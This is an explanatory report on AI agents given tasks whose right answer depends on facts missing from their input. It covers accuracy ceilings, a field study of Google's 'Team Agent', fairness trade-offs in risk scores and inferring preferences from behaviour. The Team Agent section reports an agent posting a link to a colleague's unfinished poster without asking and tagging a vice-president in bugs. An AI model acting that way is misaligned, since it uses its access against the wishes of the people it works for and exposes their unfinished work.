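# AI agents and tasks that depend on missing context

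## What it means for a task to depend on missing context

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a chat channel. For some tasks, the right answer depends on facts the agent does not have, such as who in an organisation must be satisfied, why an odd arrangement exists, or what a particular person cares about. Typical examples are setting priorities and choosing a metric, the quantity by which people will judge success.

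Suppose a manager tells an agent to choose the metric for the support team's quarterly dashboard. In 70% of the firms that would send this exact request, with the same documents available to the agent, the right metric is reply time. In the other 30%, it is the number of customers who come back with the same problem, because someone at the firm once promised a regulator to reduce it. (The percentages are made up.) An agent that picks reply time does well in most firms and badly in the rest, and it can't tell which kind of firm it is working for because none of the documents mention the promise.

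### Agent, harness and input

The model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and stops after a single answer, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, assembles what it reads and runs its steps. Anthropic, for example, describes its programming product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the model's view; and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Some people use a separate word, "scaffolding", for the instructions and tool descriptions, but here "harness" means everything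 in the agent except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees and which tools it may call. This matters for the dashboard because two agents built on the same model can differ in what they are able to find out.

Missing context is a fact that changes which answer is right but is not in the input. The input is everything the agent can read while it works: the request, its instructions, its memory and whatever its tools can reach. A file that the agent could open is part of the input even if the agent never opens it.

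A related term is the underspecified task, a request that omits or is vague about something needed to do it as intended. Many underspecified requests are harmless because the rest of the input fills the gap. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses the term more strictly, for a query that doesn't determine a single intended course of action even when combined with the available context. This stricter definition applies to the dashboard case. The paper also distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of language. "Reply time" is ambiguous because it could mean the time to the first reply or to the one that solves the problem. "Choose the metric for the dashboard" is clear English, but it is underspecified because the agent cannot tell which metric to choose.

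### The accuracy ceiling

Write x for the input, z for the hidden fact and a(x, z) for the right answer given both. In the example z is either "promise" or "no promise", and the right answer is repeat complaints in the first case and reply time in the second. The agent reads x and never z. It may answer the same way every time or toss a coin, so let q(a | x) be the probability that it gives answer a on reading x. Since z plays no part in that choice, the chance that the agent is right on x is

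sum over a of q(a | x) × P(a is right | x).

This is a weighted average of the numbers P(a is right | x), and a weighted average is never larger than the largest number in it. So the agent can do no better than to give the likeliest answer every time, and its accuracy across all its requests cannot exceed

the average over x of max over a of P(a is right | x).

For the dashboard request, that maximum is 70%. An agent that instead matches the odds, picking reply time 70% of the time and repeat complaints 30% of the time, is right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. An average over many requests can hide the problem. If half of an agent's requests are like this one, and the input fully determines the right answer for the other half, the maximum accuracy over the whole workload is 85%.

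Statisticians call the shortfall the Bayes error. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines it as the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a given distribution of data. When there are two possible answers, it is the average over x of min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer is right given the input x. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the same formula. For the dashboard, min(0.3, 0.7) gives an error rate of 30%.

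The second of these papers also considers mistakes of unequal cost, which change what the agent should do. Suppose that leaving repeat complaints off the dashboard when there was a promise costs a firm ten times as much as leaving off reply time when there was none. Choosing reply time then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and choosing repeat complaints has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. An agent that doesn't know whether there was a promise should therefore choose repeat complaints, even though that choice is wrong in 70% of firms. An agent that tries to be right as often as the ceiling allows may still be doing the wrong thing.

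Calibration does not raise the limit on accuracy either. A system is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A perfectly calibrated agent would recommend reply time, report 70% confidence, and be wrong in three firms out of ten, like any other agent. But the manager can see its doubt and may remember the promise. An agent that puts reply time on the dashboard without expressing doubt or asking a question makes a confident error in those three firms.

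### Why more skill does not raise the ceiling

Agents fall short of their ceilings for the usual reasons, such as misreading requests or knowing too little about what support teams tend to measure. More skill closes that gap. But Ushio and colleagues point out that once the gap is small, further training or a larger model is unlikely to help.

One might object that a clever enough system would pick up hints. Perhaps the firm sells insurance, or the request came from the compliance office. It would pick them up, but the hints are part of x, and the 70% is the share among firms whose inputs are identical, hints included. A better reader of hints gets closer to the ceiling and then stops. (If the promise had been in the news, and so in the model's training data, the case would be different. The example supposes that it was not.)

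*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) makes the same argument about software work at large companies, that more training on public text will not close a gap in knowledge that is private to one organisation. It compares agents to skilled engineers who have just joined a company. They also guess at conventions, break unstated rules and take up senior colleagues' time with corrections, but nobody concludes from this that they are bad at engineering.

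Experiments on much simpler tasks support this. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) gave models problems that required results from earlier steps, then restricted memory so that some of those results were lost. On the steps that needed a lost value, accuracy was 11.3%. Restoring the value raised accuracy to 100% across four models, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length gave 0%. The models could do the task but lacked a number it required. In a second task, the models had to keep track of a maximum, where a lost number often makes no difference, and accuracy without the missing value was 64.2%. These results fit the formula, in which the ceiling is low when the hidden fact is hard to guess and high when it hardly matters. However, these are toy problems in which everyone knows exactly which value is missing, whereas the manager with the dashboard may not know that anything is missing.

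Textbooks call the Bayes error "irreducible", but the word is misleading for agents. A classifier has to answer from the x it is given, whereas an agent can ask a question first and add the reply to its input. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a conversation as an input that grows with each turn, so uncertainty that is irreducible at one moment may be reducible at the next. It gives the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. It argues that this kind of uncertainty can't be "trained away", even with a knowledge base that contains the answer to every question, because it arises when the user makes the request. The ceiling therefore applies to a particular input, and if the manager adds one sentence about the regulator, the agent has a new input with a ceiling of 100%.

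### Four places where the fact may be

What the agent ought to have done about the promise depends on where the promise was.

The promise may have been in a folder of letters that the agent had permission to open but didn't. By the definition above, the promise was then in the input, the ceiling was 100%, and the error was a failure to search. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed runs on each of two benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps). In 8 of the ALFWorld runs and 11 of the AppWorld runs, the agent made this kind of error, acting before it had fetched information it needed. The samples are small, but the paper's explanation, that agents skipped the look-up when they already had a strong guess, is believable. In other failures, the model already had the information but did not use it. Better models and better harnesses can fix both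 kinds of error. *LHAW* (2026), a method for making long tasks underspecified on purpose, accordingly classes a gap as benign if the agent can fill it by exploring, for instance by listing the contents of a folder.

Or the promise may never have been written down. The head of compliance remembers it well and would mention it to anyone who asked. The agent can't find it by searching, but it would learn of it by making a clarification request (a question to a person about the task, asked before acting on the answer). The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns a fact before deciding. Counting only whether the metric is right, that value is 30 percentage points here, which the agent can weigh against the trouble of interrupting someone.

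Harder cases arise when people know the fact but do not say it. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, collects reasons from research on workplaces, and they are often mundane: employees do not know who could use what they know, nothing prompts them to share it, and they are too busy to write it down. Some hide it on purpose. The head of support may have relied on repeat complaints for years without ever connecting the habit with a dashboard, and so answer a direct question about the metric with "reply time, I suppose". Other knowledge is hard to put into words at all. Sundaresan borrows the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds: knowledge that stays unspoken because of how people happen to deal with one another, knowledge that consists of bodily skill, and knowledge that only a group holds. According to Sundaresan, an AI system that remembers its conversations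 with employees can begin to approximate the first kind but not the other two. Data can fill in what people leave out only if the fact is identifiable, meaning that enough data of the available kind would reveal it. A log of reply times will not show what someone told a regulator, however long the log is.

Finally, the missing fact may not exist yet. Suppose the firm promised the regulator "better service" and nobody has settled whether that means faster replies or fewer repeat complaints. Then z has no value, a(x, z) is undefined, and the 70% is not a percentage of anything. Kirchhof and colleagues note that the user may not know the missing information either, and in this extreme case nobody does. Asking can still be useful, because it may prompt someone to decide. But an agent that picks a metric itself is making the firm's decision for it, and it would be odd to grade that choice as right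 or wrong.

The agent fails to search in only one of these four situations, the folder of letters. Reading more of the input does not help it in the other three.

### Hayek and Polanyi

The idea that a capable decision-maker may be unable to get decisive knowledge is much older than AI. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used it to argue against central economic planning. Hayek argued that the planner's problem would be one of pure logic if all the relevant data were available, but the data are never "given" to a single mind. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central planner, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in the very ways that matter for the decision. Hayek's shipper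 could say what he knows, but Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, was interested in people who cannot. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of cyclists who keep their balance without knowing how, or with a wrong idea of how. People recognise a face at a glance, but any description they can give would fit millions of others, and medical students have to learn at the bedside what the textbook of symptoms leaves out. Polanyi later summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". He accepted that people can be conscious of such knowledge (a skier is intensely aware of every movement) and that study can sometimes bring parts of it to light.

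The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply to both arguments in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI turns local and tacit knowledge into data that can travel. It makes old archives searchable, extracts know-how from transcripts and recordings, and finds patterns that no person could list. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its sales data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect decisions to become more centralized. If they are right, facts will keep moving from people's heads into the input, and some tasks that depend on missing context today will stop doing so. They acknowledge that AI is still limited when a situation is rare and has little or no data behind it, or when a preference is peculiar to one person, but they expect these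 limits to shrink. A promise made once to one regulator looks more like these cases than like ice cream sales. An agent could learn about the promise from a recording of the meeting, if somebody made one and gave the agent access to it, but no recording can supply the answer if the firm hasn't yet decided what it promised.

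## Political, historical and personal facts that decide a task

Some tasks depend on a fact about one firm's past, such as the promise to the regulator. Others depend on who in an organisation has to agree, or on how much risk a particular person will accept. The kind of fact a task needs gives some idea of who could supply it. A colleague usually knows whose approval a plan needs, but only the patient can say how much sickness they would accept for a few more months of life. For some tasks nobody can supply the fact, because people have not yet made the choice it depends on.

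### Political facts

Political facts here are facts about authority and standing within a group, such as whose approval matters, who may see a draft, and which team's work comes first. Organisation charts and file permissions record some of these facts, and people learn the rest by working in the group.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of an agent trying to work without such facts. It studies "Team Agent", an agent that joined more than 20 teams at Google. Each team had its own copy, with its own memory and an employee-like account that let it work in the team's chats, shared documents, code and bug tracker. People could call on the agent by tagging it, and it could also act unprompted, for instance by filing a bug after reading a chat or by proposing a meeting. Over five months the deployment produced about 41,000 conversational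 turns and more than 11,000 responses from the agent. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, and the others were research scientists and program or product managers. They had used the agent for between a week and five months, and the researchers deliberately chose some who liked it and some who did not.

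One participant reported that the agent had tagged their team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It had treated the vice-president as a front-line responder, apparently because they appeared in the organisation's systems.

Another participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted the link. It had permission to open the file, but nothing in the folder showed that the participant did not want anyone to look yet.

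The developers had tried to protect confidences with a fixed rule that kept the agent from reading its one-to-one conversations when it worked in the group chat. This prevented leaks but also withheld facts the agent needed. One participant compared the agent to a human program manager, whom people message privately about things that should shape how a project runs but should not go to the whole group. Under the rule, if someone told the agent such a thing privately, it would act in the group as if nobody had told it.

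Some teams instead let one copy of the agent share its memory across several chats, and people there worried that it would repeat information in the wrong place. One participant did not want anything the agent learned in a space of 20 people to reach a space of 1,500. Another wanted an agent that could follow the team leads' private chat and use discretion about what to repeat elsewhere. Because participants did not trust the agent to do this, they moved sensitive conversations about hiring to channels it couldn't see. It is hard to think of a rule that would have made this unnecessary, since one participant said that even the engineers could not always tell which information should stay within the team.

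It was also unclear whose instructions took priority. A participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. If two of them want different things done today, the agent needs to know whose request to follow, and it may not be able to tell from a chat log in which all nine give orders.

The agent did better when the messages contained what it needed. It asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread, and a participant thought it handled this well. When a technical lead asked for a design document, the agent found one that its author had posted a month earlier and that had since got lost in the chat, and the lead approved it. But the agent also offered to set up meetings for people who were just having a lively debate, and somebody then had to turn down a meeting that neither side wanted. Qadri and colleagues similarly observe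 that the agent could read the structure of a conversation, such as how many messages each person sent, but often missed what the conversation meant to the people in it.

All of this evidence comes from one company, whose staff are unusually keen to try new AI tools. It consists of what 17 people remembered and chose to tell, so it cannot show how often each kind of error happened. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but a separate group of researchers ran the interviews and the analysis, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. The biggest limit for this report is that interviews cannot easily show whether the agent lacked a fact or overlooked it.

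### Historical facts

Team Agent also treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and cited old or speculative notes as settled policy. One morning a team of developers found a batch of comments about contradictions between documents that were successive versions of the same thing. To tell whether a plan is still in force, a reader has to know what happened after it was written.

Historical facts also explain odd arrangements. Suppose an agent is tidying a firm's billing software and finds a line that delays every invoice to one customer by 48 hours. The code doesn't show why the line is there. If it was a workaround for a fault that somebody fixed years ago, the agent should delete it. But if it was a concession that ended a dispute, deleting it will restart the dispute.

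Programmers keep better records than most professions, but they still leave out much of this context. *Lore* (2026) uses the name "Decision Shadow" for the constraints, rejected options and reasons for rejecting them that are lost when a developer saves a change to the code. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasoning behind 63 changes from five well-known open-source projects. They read everything attached to each change, including the developer's message, bug reports, reviews and comments in the code. They found the goal of the change in 61 cases, but the reason it was needed in only 34. They found alternatives that the developers had considered in 9 cases, and constraints in none.

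Some of the missing reasons may be in chats and mailing lists, which Sun and colleagues left out, and a small change may have had no alternatives worth recording. Even so, what people tried and rejected seems to be among the facts that records are least likely to contain.

People who build coding agents describe the same gap. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. One said that some knowledge passes by word of mouth, so a newcomer has to ask the developer why the code looks as it does, "but the model has no way to ask". Whether a model can ask depends on the harness. Team Agent could message people, and an agent with the same access could ask about the invoices, but it would get an answer only if whoever added the delay still works there and remembers why.

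An answer can also go out of date. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues, in a claim it labels as opinion, that the facts an agent cannot work out from code are few and specific to the project, and that their value depends on whether they are current. A note explaining the 48-hour delay is useful until the customer leaves, but after that it gives an agent a reason to keep a line of code that nobody needs.

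### What written rules leave out

A firm's written procedures may not cover such facts. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that an AI system typically receives only the procedure, while experienced staff also use its exceptions, their own judgment and their memory of what went wrong before.

Li and Zhao's main example is a customer-support rule that an agent should show empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution. A customer repeatedly asks how much the refund will be and gets angrier as the agent keeps expressing sympathy. The rule covered when to show empathy but not when empathy makes things worse. If the firm adds that the right response depends on whether the customer wants acknowledgement or a concrete remedy, somebody still has to find out which one this customer wants. If the firm tells the agent to pass "complex cases" to a person, it has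 not said what that person is supposed to judge. Li and Zhao would have the agent pass the case on when it can't tell what the customer needs. They also warn against the usual repair after a complaint, which is to add another prohibition ("don't overdo the empathy") without specifying what to check next time.

A single sentence in a manual can leave out historical facts, such as a case at the firm in which the rule failed; personal facts, such as what a particular customer wants; and political facts, such as who gets to make the judgment.

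The example is weaker than the argument, though, because the customer asked for the amount repeatedly. The decisive fact was in the conversation, and a competent agent would have changed course without any new rule. A customer who writes only "I'm very disappointed" is a better example. Li and Zhao also have not tested their account on real organisations. They list hypotheses, such as that rules with recorded exceptions will lead to fewer inappropriate actions, and describe how to check them.

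They explain more convincingly why the exceptions stay unwritten. They cite Julian Orr's study of copier technicians, who told one another stories about difficult repairs that the official manuals left out. If such a story becomes a dated record of a failure with somebody's name on it, it can count against that person later, so people may hold back the incidents from which the organisation could learn most. If reports of exceptions stop, the rule may be complete, or people may be keeping the exceptions to themselves.

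### Personal facts

Xiang Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, describes a 72-year-old with stage III lung cancer and two other illnesses, whose family is divided between aggressive treatment and palliative care. An oncologist and an AI system can read the same scans and laboratory results. Those results do not show how much toxicity the patient would accept for a chance of living longer. They also do not show whether the daughter who insists on aggressive treatment is expressing the patient's wishes or her own grief. Two patients with identical scans could therefore rightly get different treatment.

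According to Xiang Li, some of this knowledge does not exist before the conversation. A patient who has never had to say what "quality of life" means may work it out while talking to the doctor, whose questions help shape the answer. That is plausible for choices near the end of life, but many preferences are more ordinary. A violinist who won't risk numb fingers knows this before the appointment and only has to mention it.

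Xiang Li also recalls IBM's Watson for Oncology. Oncologists at several cancer centres rejected this earlier system's recommendations in up to half of cases. The explanation offered is that the system failed to account for patients' other illnesses, the local supply of drugs, insurance and cultural preferences about treatment. But other illnesses should be in the medical record, and the supply of drugs is a fact about the hospital, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how often an unstated personal preference decides a case.

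Personal facts also decide more ordinary tasks. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a post from early 2025, gives the example of planning a child's summer, which requires knowing what the child enjoys and when friends, relatives and other carers are free. The post predicted that the AI systems of the time would struggle with such tasks, partly because of weak planning and memory. Better models and harnesses can fix those weaknesses, but an agent would still need to find out or be told facts such as when the grandparents are free.

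### Priorities nobody has settled

Sometimes people disagree about what they want, or have never decided. Xiang Li borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where information is missing, and equivocality, where people interpret the same information in conflicting ways. More data can reduce uncertainty, but equivocality lasts until the people involved negotiate a common view.

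Lyu and colleagues came across a good example. At one participant's organisation, AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million lines a month. The participant could not connect lines of code with money and did not know how much value the tools had added. Suppose a manager there asks an agent to choose the metric for the tools' success. The agent could count lines of code, but the participant saw a rise in that number as a warning sign and thought it a poor target. It could measure how early projects finish, or how many employees leave. The participant also suggested, under the name "swimming-pool metric", whether employees had more time to enjoy life outside work. Each choice implies a different view of what the tools are for. The agent could search every file and interview every manager without finding the right answer, because the organisation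 has to decide first. (Whether it should leave that decision to an agent is a separate question.)

Missing facts and unsettled priorities can occur in the same task, which makes them easy to confuse. In another of Xiang Li's cases, an aid organisation must divide scarce medical supplies among three refugee camps during an outbreak. An optimisation program recommends sending 60% to the camp with the highest infection rate and 10% to a camp that houses a persecuted minority. Local governments have inflated their casualty figures. Correct figures would improve the allocation, but they would not settle whether the minority's camp should get more than its infection rate implies. That depends on what the organisation means by need.

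Xiang Li oversimplifies in concluding from such cases that AI can help when the bottleneck is missing information but not when it is conflicting interpretations. The promise to the regulator is plainly a piece of missing information, but no AI system can supply it unless somebody passes it on. And an agent can be useful in a dispute about priorities, for example by working out how each proposal would affect each side.

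### The strangers test

A task depends on missing context if a skilled newcomer with the same documents and tools as the agent would still need a fact about the place or person involved to choose between two reasonable answers. If the newcomer could settle the matter by working carefully with those materials, the task does not depend on missing context.

The test is whether the strangers could rule out the other answer, even if they agree. Given the support dashboard, both might pick reply time because it is right in most firms, but they would be wrong in three firms out of ten, and they could not rule out the other answer without knowing about the promise. The invoice delay and the cancer treatment pass the test for the same reason. The metric for coding tools is different because the strangers would need a decision, which no fact could replace.

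Team Agent's errors don't all come from missing context. A missing fact probably explains the poster error, because "can't wait to show you" fits both an owner who is ready and one who is not, though a tactful stranger would have asked before posting the link. It probably doesn't explain the vice-president error. Anyone who could see the organisation chart and a few months of bug reports would know that executives don't usually fix bugs, so if the agent had access to both, it lacked judgment.

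Some tasks that look contextual can be decided from information the agent can find. One of the changes that Sun and colleagues studied removed ALPN support from OkHttp, a program that other software uses to communicate over the web. ALPN lets a program and a server agree on which protocol to use. The developer's message, "Dropping ALPN support", gives no reason. But an agent deciding whether to restore the feature could find the reason, unlike the one for the invoice delay. The documentation in the changed file mentions a bug in Android 4.4, two linked reports describe the crash it caused, and one of them lists the workarounds that the developers considered. Two able strangers would find all this and could judge whether the bug still matters, so the task fails the test. If an agent restored the feature without checking these sources, the fault would be its failure to search.

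Organisations sometimes believe that knowledge exists only in people's heads when it is also in their files. Meta (2026) had more than 50 specialised agents read all of the more than 4,100 files in a large data-processing system and write short guides to it. The company describes the guides as knowledge that had previously existed only in engineers' heads, but if agents could produce them by reading the files, much of that knowledge was in the files too. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent moving an old program to a new system dropped a rule that excluded one category from a list. The rule was easy to miss because an optional setting controlled it, but the agent could have read it in the old code.

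In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame many failures of coding agents on conventions that developers never write down. In their example, an agent had to write a function that sets up a document-search engine. Its code ran without errors but failed every test because it missed two of the project's conventions. The project puts each search query into a fixed template before processing it, so the documents needed the same template. Other parts of the program look up their language model in a shared list, so the function had to add the model to that list. No comment or document stated either convention, and the agent's record of its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected anything was missing.

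Reading more did not help that agent much. It ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, since overtaken by newer models, and solved 19.1% of such tasks at the first attempt. Giving it the source code that each solution relied on raised its success rate by about a fifth, to roughly 23%, and summaries of that code added little. Jiang and colleagues then had agents practise by rewriting other functions in the same project and comparing the results with the originals. With the lessons from this practice, all drawn from the project's own code, agents solved about 17% more tasks than with the best rival method. Two strangers with an afternoon to read the code might well miss both conventions, but if they had time to run the program and see where their version went wrong, they would not need to ask anyone. The agent could also run code, so the task fails the test, even though the developers may have thought that only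 they knew the answer.

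## Why records and observed behaviour do not settle a metric or a priority

The coding agents in the last example could learn a project's unwritten conventions by comparing their attempts with the original functions. An agent trying to work out a metric or a priority seldom has an original to check against. A firm's records can help, including the outcomes it has measured, the choices its staff have made, and the work of experts who did the job before. But several mathematical results show that even complete records, read without error, can leave the answer undetermined.

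### Conflicting measures of fairness

Suppose a manager asks an agent whether a risk score "works equally well" for two groups of people, and gives it every past score and outcome. Even then, two ordinary statistics may support opposite answers.

This happened with COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims on the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that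 both were true.

They are connected by an identity:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct. The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders rated high risk, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. The identity follows from counting the people in a group of N. Of these, p × N reoffend, and multiplying by the true positive rate gives the number of correct high-risk ratings. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of wrong to correct high-risk ratings, gives the number of wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ratings by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

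Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a score has a PPV and a true positive rate of 0.8 in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 100 | 40 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

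A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, yet people in group A who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to get one. The false positive rates can be equalised, but then another measure becomes unequal. If the PPV stays at 80%, lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% means the score identifies only 100 of its 500 reoffenders, compared with 160 of the 200 in group B. Raising group B's rate to 20% instead produces 160 wrong high-risk ratings alongside the 160 correct ones, so only half of the high-risk ratings in that group are correct.

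In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The error rates therefore had to differ at any cut-off where high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap in error rates at the higher cut-off they preferred.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that reoffenders have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that non-reoffenders have the same average score, x, in both groups. A calibrated score's average over a group equals the group's base rate, p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. Two groups with different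 base rates can share the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score is never wrong. The result applies to human judges as well as software, and it holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

A perfect predictor would escape the conflict, but no amount of skill can make predictions perfect when the input does not determine the outcome. This is also why accuracy has a ceiling.

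A better reply is that one of the measures is the right one. Kleinberg and colleagues do think calibration is crucial. If a given score meant a 60% risk in one group and 40% in the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. This is a good reason to want calibration, but it doesn't show that the error rates are unimportant, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend how to resolve the conflict.

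Knowing what the score is for would help the agent. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, wrong ratings seriously harm the people who get them. Chouldechova notes that courts also use some scores to direct help towards people. A wrong rating may then do its recipient little harm, while people the score misses go without help. The table above could be identical in both cases. Even among settings where missing a reoffender is the worse error, estimates of how much worse range from 2.6 times to more than 15. Data on more defendants would make the percentages more precise, but the manager would still have to say which percentage matters, as Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The manager may already know the answer from a law or policy, but if nobody has decided, there is no answer for the agent to find.

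### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute agreed on which outcome to predict, but in health care the choice of outcome has itself caused problems. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra-care programmes, which gave people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The score predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year.

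At one large hospital, with 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the score predicted costs as its makers intended. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

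Cost looks like a metric that people adopted by default. Insurance claims record it precisely, whereas health has no single measure. Using cost was also customary. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. The choice also made some sense, since the programmes existed partly to save money.

The usual accuracy checks would have given little warning. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, one to predict total cost, one to predict avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model.

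Doctors did not correct the problem either, although they saw the patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, about the same as the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

Records can still help in choosing a metric. A careful analyst or agent could have compared the hospital's diagnoses and laboratory results with the programme's stated aim and noticed that cost was a poor stand-in, which is roughly what the researchers did. Choosing a replacement is harder, because avoidable cost and chronic conditions are both defensible and favour different patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool, AEquity, that can compare these outcomes using only 1,024 patient records and pick the one that minimises a given bias, but somebody must first specify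 the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, the manufacturer then helped the researchers build a version that predicted a mixture of cost and illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The mixture was a compromise between two aims, and patient records do not specify how much weight each should have.

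### Reading wishes from behaviour

Like outcomes, a firm's past choices can fail to reveal what it is trying to achieve. Suppose the log shows that the head of support always clears easy tickets before hard ones. The log would look the same whether the head wants as many customers as possible to get a quick reply, or wants the hard cases solved first but keeps putting them off.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The reward, R, is a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into actions and includes the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The planner and reward together produce behaviour, p(R). The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both p and R.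 To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing.

For any reward R, one can imagine a planner that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour anyway, so an observer who makes no assumptions about the planner can't rule out any reward. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which that action is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

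Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because they need little more than a list of what the person does. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another describes a person who always wants to do exactly what they are doing.

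A third kind of pair is more troubling because it keeps all the detail of the true explanation but reverses the reward. If p is the true planner and R is the true reward, let −p be a planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. Pairing −p with −R leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R). The program is only a couple of symbols longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a head of support who wants quick replies and is fairly good at getting them from one who wants slow replies and is consistently very bad at getting them. An agent that believed the second account would try to help by delaying every reply.

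Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their proofs about the absurd pairs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest description.

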